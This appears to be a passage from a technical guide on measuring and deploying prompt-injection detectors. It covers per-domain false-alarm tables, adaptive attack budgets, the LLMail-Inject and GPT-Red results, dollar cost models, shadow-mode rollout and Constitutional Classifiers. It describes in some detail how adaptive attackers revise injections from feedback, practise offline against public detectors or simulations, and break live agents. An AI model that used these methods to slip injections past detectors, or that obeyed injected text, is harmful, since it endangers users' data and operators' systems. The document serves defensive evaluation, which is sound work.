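A team whose detector serves several kinds of application should report the results for each kind in a separate row. In this invented example, a company uses the same detector and threshold for email, customer records, web pages and code. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

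| Domain | Share of inputs | Benign samples flagged | Tasks blocked | Injected samples caught | In training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 70% | 8 of 10,000: 0.08% (0.04–0.16%) | 0.7% | 176 of 200: 88% (83–92%) | Yes |
| Customer records | 20% | 10 of 5,000: 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) | 0.9% | 150 of 200: 75% (69–80%) | Yes |
| Web pages | 8% | 30 of 3,000: 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 6% | 80 of 200: 40% (33–47%) | No |
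| Code | 2% | 25 of 1,000: 2.5% (1.7–3.7%) | 45% | 130 of 200: 65% (58–71%) | No |

The benign samples are representative, and hard benign samples are in a separate table. The team measured blocked tasks on recordings of complete tasks. The code row is high because the coding agent reads dozens of files in a single task. The last column shows whether the detector was trained on complete texts of that kind. Liu's results suggest this is worth knowing before trusting the other figures.

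The traffic-weighted average multiplies each domain's rate by its share of inputs and adds up the results. For false alarms, this gives

0.70 × 0.08 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 2.5 ≈ 0.23 per cent.

If the company processes 100,000 inputs a day and few are attacks, it should expect about 230 false alarms a day, which is the right number for deciding how many reviewers to hire. If web pages grew to 28 per cent of inputs and email shrank to 50 per cent, the average false-alarm rate would rise to 0.41 per cent. The team could calculate this without running the detector again.

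But a low overall rate doesn't help the coding agent's users, who lose 45 per cent of their tasks. The worst row shows whether the detector is unusable for any one application's users.

The traffic-weighted average detection rate is 81 per cent, but it predicts the share of attacks caught only if attackers spread their efforts in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, which they have no reason to do. Anyone can publish a web page, and the detector misses most injections there. If 80 per cent of attacks came through web pages and the rest by email, it would catch about 50 per cent of them. An attacker who knew the weakest domain and could reach it would face a detection rate of 40 per cent, the lowest in that column. Since the team rarely knows where attacks will arrive, it should give the lowest rate more attention than the average.

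The worst row can also look worse than it is, because the lowest of many measurements is often partly due to chance. If a company tested 20 domains with 50 injected samples each, and the true detection rate was 75 per cent in every domain, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 64 per cent. The team should test a domain again with fresh samples before retraining a detector for it.

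## Measuring detection against attackers who adapt

Suppose the email assistant's detector flags 196 of 200 stored attacks, a detection rate of 98 per cent. An attacker who learns which four it missed can send only those, reducing the detection rate to zero. The 98 per cent rate applies to an attacker who picks from the stored attacks at random. It is an upper bound for an attacker who chooses well, because they can always use the stored attacks and may find better ones.

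A defence can perform much worse against attackers who adapt than it did in its original tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

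An adaptive test can still make a defence look stronger than it is if the attacker is weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that a ready-made attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and changing its number of turns didn't seem to help. The paper's own attacker broke 6 of the 80 with a budget of only 25 queries.

### Knowing the defence and learning from it

People use "adaptive" for two abilities. The first is designing an attack for a known defence before sending anything, and the second is revising an attack after seeing how the defence responds. Someone who reads a detector's documentation and then sends a single email has only the first ability. Damianakis and Psounis give AutoPI a transcript after every attempt but no information about which defences are in place, so it has only the second. Nasr and colleagues complain that many evaluations test only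 this second ability, using a general-purpose attack tool that nobody has fitted to the defence.

A test report therefore has to say more than "adaptive". For the email assistant, a team might fix two sets of conditions in advance:

| Setting | Outside sender | Well-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The assistant reads email and probably has a filter | The detector's name, version and documentation |
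| Feedback | None | The detector's score after each attempt |
| Attempts | 5 emails per goal | 500 emails per goal |
| Stopping rule | First success or fifth email | First success or 500th email |
| Success | The assistant carries out the goal | The assistant carries out the goal |

How well attackers can adapt depends greatly on the feedback they get. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have full access to the model, those who see its scores and those who see only its final output. The same levels apply to a detector. A score is more useful to an attacker than a verdict because it shows how close a blocked attempt came to passing. A stranger who emails an assistant usually sees neither, and learns that an attack worked only if it has a visible result, such as the assistant sending them a customer list. In a purple-team exercise, the red team sees everything, which helps it find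 faults quickly but makes it better informed than most real attackers.

Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Adapt, an adaptive test for browser agents. They define success before testing an injection. Before each attempt, they restore the test environment to the same checkpoint, then insert the injection and run the agent. If the attack fails, one language model reviews what happened and another revises the injection. The search periodically returns to the original injection and the best candidates so far, so it doesn't get stuck on one line of revisions. It stops when the attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

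The blue team must not change the detector during a measured run. After the blue team repairs the detector, the red team has to search for attacks again, because replaying its earlier ones is only a regression test.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

The formula for blocked tasks also applies to missed attacks. If a detector misses each of *k* independent attempts with probability *m*, the chance of at least one miss is

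1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

If a detector misses 2 per cent of attacks, an attacker has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one past it in ten independent attempts, and about a 64 per cent chance in 50. Cutting the miss rate to 0.2 per cent lowers the chance in 50 attempts to 9.5 per cent, but the attacker needs only about ten times as many attempts to regain the earlier chance of success, which is 63 per cent with 500 attempts.

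Real attempts aren't independent. Most detectors give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked email achieves nothing, and a lightly edited copy will often fail too. Goals and entry points also differ in difficulty. If the detector misses every attack at one of 50 entry points and none at the others, its average miss rate is 2 per cent, but an attacker confined to one of the other 49 will never succeed. Both effects keep the real success rate below the formula's. Feedback raises it, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

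Published results for models show the first two effects. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives figures for two later models. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 come from the model's system card and are for the model working through a graphical interface without added safeguards. The fourth column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

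| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates fall furthest below the formula's predictions at the largest budgets, probably because attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios and the remaining attempts go into the hard ones.

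*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacking model that made a series of independent attempts with a copy that revised its attack after each response. With the same number of queries, the copy that used this feedback succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

A *success curve* is the clearest way to report all this. The horizontal axis shows the number of attempts, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt has succeeded so far. A detector team should draw one curve for getting past the detector and another for achieving the attacker's goal. Each scenario must run until it succeeds or uses its full budget of attempts, because a scenario that the red team abandoned after 20 attempts can't count as unbroken at 50. As with blocked tasks, the team should calculate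 confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios.

The choice of horizontal axis also matters. Damianakis and Psounis found that one attempt by PIMiner used about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, so they compare tools using equal amounts of computing. That makes sense for choosing a tool, but the number of emails is the better measure for judging the risk to a mailbox.

A low attack success rate can still rise as the attacker makes more queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 13 per cent of attacks on the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded at 150 queries and 34 per cent at the maximum budget. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60 per cent of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36 per cent when the attacker was limited to one. The broader search had evidently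 spent too little effort on the most effective technique.

Even if the curve stays at zero, a different attack could still succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Only one of nine defence configurations held. It used a filter in ordinary code to check the model's replies before they reached the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent samples, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.02 per cent. But the rule also assumes that future attacks come from the same population as past ones, and an attacker can try something else. Willison (2026) makes this point about an email agent that withstood 6,000 attempts, and still advises against using such agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

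### LLMail-Inject: people against an email assistant

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest gave attackers generous conditions. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. Each submission was an email meant to make a simulated assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email.

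The organisers explained how each defence worked and did not penalise failed attempts. After each submission, teams learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether that message had the right address and content. Teams couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool.

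Three of the defences were detectors: Prompt Shield, Microsoft's text classifier; TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads the emails; and a judge. The fourth, spotlighting, marks the emails as data so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in them. The fifth combined all four.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Stored attacks caught | Ordinary emails flagged |
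|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| Judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The first column covers teams that attempted the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The second is an average over all levels in the first phase. For the third, the researchers replayed 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The fourth uses 1,000 real Enron emails.

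The judge's row has results from both kinds of test. The judge caught 99.4 per cent of the stored attacks, but nearly a third of the teams that attacked it at the hardest level eventually got past it and achieved the goal. Most of the stored attacks targeted other defences, while these teams could keep revising theirs until one got through.

The number of attempts depends on more than the detector. Prompt Shield missed about 40 per cent of the stored attacks, but successful teams still needed 89 attempts on average, so much of the difficulty must have been getting the assistant to do exactly what they wanted. The averages are also rough, because they leave out teams that never succeeded and because the standard deviation for each defence is larger than the average.

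The detectors were also compared at different false-alarm rates. Prompt Shield flagged none of the Enron emails and the judge flagged 50. With a lower threshold, Prompt Shield might have caught more attacks while raising only as many false alarms as the judge, which would have narrowed the judge's lead.

The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on how the test defines success. In the first phase, about 180,000 of 371,000 submissions went undetected, but only about 3,000 of those achieved the full goal. The success rate is therefore near 50 per cent if evading the detector is enough, but less than 1 per cent if the attack must achieve its full goal.

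The assistant called its email tool for 4 per cent of undetected submissions and 19 per cent of detected ones. *LLMail-Inject* interprets this as a trade-off in which an email disguised well enough to pass a detector is less likely to get the model to follow its instructions. The counting method may explain some of the gap, because where spotlighting was the only defence, there was no detector and every submission counted as undetected, including those that failed because of spotlighting.

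For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. Nobody got past all the defences combined with GPT-4o-mini. This result is encouraging, but the organisers changed so much at once that it doesn't show which change helped. The 10 per cent false-positive rate in the table would be too high for a real mailbox, as the researchers acknowledge.

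Attackers who adapt to one set of defences don't necessarily become harder for every detector to catch. The original Prompt Shield caught 42.5 per cent of the second-phase attacks that triggered the email tool, down from 60.4 per cent in the first phase, while TaskTracker's rate rose from 76.1 to 89.6 per cent.

### GPT-Red: a trained attacker against models

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. In each round of training for indirect injection, it receives a goal and one piece of text that it may change, such as a search result or an email. It sees the user's latest message and can try a limited number of attacks on the defending model before submitting one. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting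 it and finishing the user's task.

GPT-Red and the defenders learn at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as old ones stop working. In early trials with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

In OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026), Wallace and colleagues compare GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Part of that lead comes from GPT-Red's ability to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test its attempts. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack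 that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The new model resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset except one, which the researchers attribute to a grading error. In the same scenarios, GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4 per cent of its attempts, a weakness that a static test would have missed.

In outside tests reported by Schneier, attackers with 15 attempts broke GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, 20.0 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. That rate is closer to OpenAI's figure than it looks, since a success rate of 1.5 per cent per attempt would give about 20 per cent over 15 independent attempts. The lack of improvement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's figure. Training on GPT-Red's attacks may have helped mostly against similar attacks. However, the comparison comes from figures that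 promote a rival's model, and the outside test used different attacks from OpenAI's.

All of these numbers measure how well a model resists injections. Wallace and colleagues left out system-level safeguards, which they note makes attacks succeed more often than in practice. GPT-Red's results therefore don't include a detection rate for any detector. A classifier might miss an injection that no longer fools GPT-5.6, or easily flag one that still does.

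To measure how much a detector helps, a team has to run the same adaptive attacker with the detector off and then on. Removing the flagged attacks from the first run isn't enough, because an attacker who meets a detector will change tactics. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 come closer to this comparison. Added safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent. The models and settings differ, but the formula would predict a smaller relative reduction over 200 attempts than on a single attempt.

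### Unlimited attackers and real ones

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of graphics processors. One objection is that every detector will eventually fail such a test. If the only result is "broken", a detector that withstands 500 attempts looks no better than one that withstands 90.

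Real attackers also face limits that most tests leave out. In Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, for example, the defender treats every attempt as a fresh interaction, whereas a live application can remember who sent the last one. Suppose an application closes an account after three flagged messages, and its detector independently misses 2 per cent of attacks. An attacker gets nothing through if the detector flags the first three messages, so each account offers a chance of

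1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent.

An attacker would need about 17 accounts to match the 64 per cent chance of success that 50 attempts without penalty would give. That is a serious obstacle if opening an account requires a payment or proof of identity.

Limits of this kind protect a shop's chatbot better than an email assistant. A blocked attacker can easily get a new email address, and blocking senders after a few flags would eventually cut off a supplier whose automatic notices cause false alarms. A limit on each mailbox also does little against someone who writes to 10,000 mailboxes. If the mailboxes all use the same detector and threshold, a text that passes in one will probably pass in the rest.

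Attackers can avoid a live system's rate limits by practising elsewhere. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first tried many messages on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents. Rate limits on the live agent would not have restricted the attempts in the simulation. Attackers can also practise freely against any detector they can download, such as Prompt Guard 2.

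Keeping a detector private makes it harder for attackers to practise against it, but how much harder is uncertain. GPT-Red's attacks on one model often failed on others, while the stored LLMail-Inject attacks worked on GPT-4o 58 per cent of the time, although nobody had written them for that model. Both results concern attacks on models, and detectors may behave differently.

Attempt budgets are a fair basis for comparing detectors if they cover only attempts against the live system. For a private detector, the team can use the success curve to find the attackers' success rate at a realistic number of live attempts. For a public detector, the red team should have its own copy to practice on without limit, and the budget should cover only the emails it sends to the live system.

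## Deciding whether to deploy a detector

A team that has measured a detector's errors still has to decide whether to switch it on. Missed injections and false alarms do different kinds of damage, so the team needs a common unit, and money is the obvious one:

expected cost = missed injections × chance that the application obeys them × harm per successful attack + false alarms × cost per false alarm.

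### Two operating points in dollars

In this invented example, the email assistant reads a million inputs, 100 of which contain an injection. Each successful attack costs the company $5,000, and each false alarm costs $1. At operating point A, the detector catches 80 per cent of the injections at an FPR of 1 per cent, so it misses 20 and raises about 10,000 false alarms. At point B, which has a higher threshold, it catches 50 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, so it misses 50 and raises about 1,000 false alarms.

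If the assistant obeys 5 per cent of the injections it reads, the company loses 100 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $25,000 without a detector. Point A costs

20 × 0.05 × $5,000 + 10,000 × $1 = $15,000,

and the same sum for point B comes to $13,500. The table repeats the calculation for an assistant that obeys a tenth as often and for one that obeys ten times as often.

| Injections obeyed | No detector | Point A | Point B |
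|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 | $10,500 | $2,250 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $15,000 | $13,500 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $60,000 | $126,000 |

Point B saves more than it costs when the assistant obeys more than 0.4 per cent of injections, and point A does so when the assistant obeys more than 2.5 per cent. Above 6 per cent, A is better than B. The expected loss is the obedience rate multiplied by the number of injections and the harm, so a tenfold error in any one of them moves the company to a different row. At 5 per cent obedience, B beats A only if a false alarm costs more than about 83 cents.

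The obedience rate has to use the same unit as the team's formula, whether that is injections or attackers. Anthropic reports that injections in a Gray Swan benchmark fooled Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The first figure fits a formula that counts injections, and at that rate the detector would not be worthwhile at either operating point. The second is the chance that at least one attempt in the series succeeds, so it fits a formula that counts attackers.

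An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. A thousand attacks that average $5,000 might be 999 that cost almost nothing and one that costs $5 million, which a small company might not survive. Such a company could reasonably accept more false alarms than the formula implies.

*ConfGuard* (2026) applies similar accounting to a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. Under a combined attack, each decision cost $1,065 with no defence, $587 with a defensive prompt and $55 with the full monitoring system. But another attack forced the monitor to keep handing decisions to staff, which cost $43 per decision in labour and achieved no useful maintenance. An outsider can exploit a prompt-injection detector in the same way, by sending harmless emails that look like attacks to run up the cost of false alarms.

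The maintenance study also shows how a cost model can mislead. Under one attack, the unprotected agent seemed to cost nothing only because it never acted on the failure forecasts and the model left out the cost of its inspections.

### When the detector and the model fail together

The formula requires the chance that the assistant obeys an injection the detector *missed*, which may differ from its chance of obeying injections in general. At 5 per cent obedience, the assistant in the example would obey five of the 100 injections. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the assistant's failures, the detector at point A misses about one of those five. But if it misses four of them, the attacks cost $20,000 and the false alarms $10,000, for a total of $30,000, which is more than the cost of having no detector.

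The two failures could easily occur together. Developers of detectors and of models train on the same public attacks, so a new technique may get past both. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another possible cause. In a controlled experiment, detectors reacted to harmful-sounding content rather than to the structure of an injection, so they gave low scores to injections inside harmless text. A judge had a similar weakness. A polite request to update a supplier's bank details contains nothing alarming, so both the detector and the assistant may miss it.

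Some evidence suggests the opposite. The LLMail-Inject results suggested that emails disguised well enough to pass a detector were less likely to control the assistant, and the models in BrowseSafe++ could usually flag the injections they went on to follow. A team therefore can't assume that the attacks its detector misses are more likely to work on the assistant, or less likely, or by how much. It should run many of the missed attacks through the assistant and count how many work. If the assistant obeys one of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the obedience rate runs from about 1 to 24 per cent, which is too wide to decide between A and B.

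### Running the whole application with and without the detector

A more direct method is to run the complete application with the detector off and then on, using the same model, tasks and attack budget. He and colleagues distinguish three results: the attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks the agent completes (*utility under attack*) and the share of clean tasks it completes (*benign utility*). The numbers below are invented.

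| | Detector off | On, stops the task | On, removes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Attacked tasks completed | 70% | 18% | 74% |
| Clean tasks completed | 88% | 87% | 87% |

Stopping the task when the detector flags text prevents slightly more attacks than removing the flagged text, but it also lets anyone who can send an email interrupt the user's work. With the text removed, the assistant completes more of the attacked tasks than it would without a detector, because it recovers some that an injection would have hijacked.

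Safeguards can make very little difference to how often attacks succeed. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded with no added safeguards, 7.6 per cent with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8, 10.8 and 1.9 per cent.

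The team should measure delay and running cost in the same runs. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 44 milliseconds for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 and 3.9 seconds for a judge based on GPT-5.5, including the time to reach its server. For an agent that checks 50 inputs one after another, Prompt Guard 2 would add about two seconds to a task and the judge more than three minutes. Skipping text that can't plausibly hold an injection reduces the delay. The filter for dates and ID numbers that Dingeto describes cut the average per record from 83 to 45 milliseconds.

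Small running costs add up. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) presents InjectDefuser, a defence for models that identify phishing sites. The defence adds at least 573 tokens to each request, which costs about $0.00072. Over a million inputs that is about $720, more than the $250 saved at point B with 0.5 per cent obedience.

### What to do with a flag

The choice of response determines the price of a false alarm, so the team should settle it before choosing the threshold.

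| Response | When the flag is right | When the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the task | The attack fails, but so does the user's task | The user loses the task |
| Remove the flagged text | The task continues without the injection | The assistant works from incomplete information |
| Ask the user | The user can stop the attack, if they recognise it | The user answers a needless question |
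| Restrict tools | The assistant can't send, pay or delete, but may still give a false answer | Tasks that only involve reading continue as usual |
| Log only | The attack continues, and the team can investigate later | A reviewer may waste time on it |

Blocking suits jailbreaks better than injections. He and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a jailbreak because the user's own request is harmful. In an indirect injection, such as one hidden in an email, the user has done nothing wrong and still needs the rest of the email.

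Removing flagged text lets the assistant continue the task, but the user may never learn that something is missing. If the detector wrongly removes a paragraph about a new delivery date, the assistant will confidently give the wrong date in its summary. The assistant should tell the user when it has left something out. The amount of text removed also matters, because if one flagged comment causes a whole support ticket to be dropped, anyone who can comment can hide the ticket.

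Anthropic runs classifiers over the screenshots seen by a model that operates a computer. When the classifiers detect a possible injection, Anthropic steers the model to ask the user for confirmation. This works best when the question is about a specific action, such as sending a file to an unfamiliar address, because few users can judge whether a web page contains an injection. If most questions come from false alarms, users will learn to click "yes".

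Restricting tools can change which operating point is cheapest. Suppose nine in ten tasks only involve reading, so that a false alarm costs 10 cents on average instead of $1, and the restriction still stops every flagged attack. At 5 per cent obedience, the cost of point A falls from $15,000 to $6,000, and that of B from $13,500 to $12,600. The company can then use A's lower threshold and catch 80 per cent of injections instead of 50 per cent.

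Logging alone does not prevent attacks, but the team has more time to examine a log than to judge an email before the assistant reads it. mbgsec (2026), a security blog, considers detecting an attack afterwards much easier than preventing it. The amount of work still depends on how many alerts are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when 2 per cent of an agent's runs contained a successful attack, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. The detector flagged 21.8 per cent of failed attacks, which the study counts as false alerts, although a security team would probably want to know about them.

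Another option is to pass uncertain inputs to a slower reviewer, which Lan and colleagues tried with GPT-5.5. To reduce missed attacks to 1 per cent, the first detector had to send the reviewer more than 91.8 per cent of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked 41 to 46 per cent of the benign ones. This was partly because the researchers had set the reviewer's threshold so low that it flagged 98.6 per cent of benign samples during calibration.

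Lan and colleagues assigned their test results a cost of 1 unit for each false alarm, 100 for each miss and 0.5 for each review, which averaged about 1.4 units per input. With those values, blocking everything would have cost only 0.12 units per input, since 88 per cent of the test inputs were attacks. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, letting everything through would cost 0.01 units per input, the same as reviewing 2 per cent of the traffic. They call their cost values illustrative and warn against applying the results to live systems, where attacks are far rarer.

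### A written release rule

The team should write down its release conditions before seeing the final results, or it may be tempted to adjust the conditions to fit the results. This hypothetical rule is for a company whose detector serves several applications.

| Condition | Limit | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| FPR in each domain | Below 0.1% | At most 4 flags in 10,000 independent benign texts |
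| Tasks blocked in each domain | Below 1% | At most 4 blocked in 1,000 independent clean tasks |
| FPR on hard benign samples | Below 10% | At most 38 flags in 500 samples |
| Detection in each domain | Above 60% | At least 132 of 200 working attacks caught |
| Detection in each attack family | Above 50% | At least 59 of 100 working attacks caught |
| Adaptive test, 500 attempts per scenario | Attacker succeeds in under 10% of scenarios | At most 3 of 80 scenarios |

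For each limit, the last column shows the count required for 95 per cent confidence that the detector's true rate meets it, so the measured rate has to be better than the limit by a margin. For example, a detector that catches 122 of 200 attacks has a measured rate of 61 per cent but doesn't pass, because its true rate could easily be below 60 per cent.

Shire and Kim used the 10 per cent limit on hard benign samples as their target and 5 per cent as a stricter reference point. When they looked for thresholds that met these limits, they excluded any at which the detector caught fewer than half of the attacks, because a detector can meet any false-positive limit by flagging almost nothing. A release rule needs minimum detection rates for the same reason.

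If the list of conditions is long, some good detectors will also fail by chance. A detector with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of ten independent conditions has only a 35 per cent chance of meeting them all. Larger samples reduce this problem. The team can also agree in advance to allow one retest on fresh samples, but with unlimited retests a poor detector would eventually pass.

The rule should name an owner who can change the threshold or switch off blocking without calling a meeting. It should also cover what happens when the detector crashes or takes too long. An assistant that only summarises mail could continue without the detector's verdict, but one that makes payments should wait. If the detector fails in one domain, the company can still use it elsewhere, or choose a milder response in that domain and recalculate the limits.

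### Shadow mode, limited blocking and full use

A detector that passes on stored samples should next run in *shadow mode*, scoring live traffic and recording its verdicts without blocking anything. The team can count how often it would have flagged an input or stopped a task. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so when attacks are rare, the flag rate is practically an upper limit on the live FPR, even before anyone has labelled a message. Reviewers can read a random sample of the flags to estimate how many were correct.

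Missed attacks are harder to find. Reviewers can overlook some if they read only the texts that scored just below the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* warns that a detector can rate a real attack as almost certainly harmless, and in Lan and colleagues' test, the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.011. The team should therefore also look for messages the assistant sent or payments it made that the user didn't request, and trace them back to the text that prompted them.

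Shadow mode can't show how people react to a block. Users may rephrase a request, give up or forward the message to a private account. In the next stage, the team switches on blocking for a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares their task completion rate with everyone else's. If users normally complete 90 per cent of tasks, the team needs about 14,000 independent tasks in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point.

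If the limits hold, the company can extend blocking to everyone, while keeping the option to return to shadow mode. The red team should send a few agreed test attacks through the live system at each stage, because a setting that worked in the test environment may not have reached production.

### Monitoring and retesting

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that testing and filters can't remove every failure, so companies should expect incidents and keep the records they need to investigate them. For prompt injection, these records include each retrieved document's source, author and date of last change, a digital fingerprint of the passage the model read, and where in the prompt the application placed outside content. They also recommend checking tool outputs for unexpected fields or unusually long text. This is a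 position paper, and it doesn't measure how well these recommendations work.

A sudden change in the flag rate is a simple warning sign. Suppose the detector normally flags 100 of the 100,000 inputs it checks each day. If the flags were independent, chance alone would move the daily count up or down by about 10, so a day with 140 flags is worth investigating. The cause could be an attack campaign or a new automatic footer. A sudden fall to zero is just as suspicious, because the application may have stopped sending text to the detector. Real flags cluster, so the team should base its alarm limits on the variation it saw in shadow mode.

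A steady flag rate doesn't prove that the detector still works, because a new kind of attack that it misses leaves no trace in the count. The team should therefore rerun the tests after any of these events:

- a new version of the detector, its threshold or the way it divides texts;
- a new model in the application, or a change to its instructions;
- a new tool, document format, language or group of users;
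- a confirmed attack that the detector missed;
- a public report of a technique that isn't in the attack set;
- a fixed date, such as the end of each quarter, if nothing else has triggered a test.

The list should include a change of model, even when the detector stays the same, because a new model alters the obedience rate and may change which operating point is cheapest. Zhang and colleagues also list refreshed search indexes and altered settings as causes of drift, and a company can easily make these changes without telling the detector's owner.

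### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much its Constitutional Classifiers improve robustness and how much they increase refusals and compute use. The classifiers target jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than prompt injections, but their developers faced a similar deployment decision. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden topics.

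In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype designed mainly for robustness. They invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one. Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

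One reported attack seemed to succeed until the researchers traced the result to a fault in the deployment, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output. Testing the classifier alone would not have found the fault.

For the next version, the developers expanded the list of permitted topics and switched to a smaller model. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed false alarms to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of multi-turn chats. This version blocked 95 per cent of constructed jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the unguarded model. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. However, the red teamers had spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so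 their results are poor evidence for the later version, which was the one people could use.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited the first generation's separate checks on inputs and outputs. They replaced these checks with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce compute, they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of the exchange classifier and later replaced it with a probe. In the final system, the probe also contributes to the decision on anything it passes on.

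| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The researchers ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent. It would have refused slightly more traffic than the two classifiers in sequence, but it used one-eighth of the compute.

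The fall in cost is the clearest result. The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems had the same true rate, chance alone would favour the last system at least this much about 15 per cent of the time. The researchers also changed the bounty and the questions between some of the tests. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak against the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

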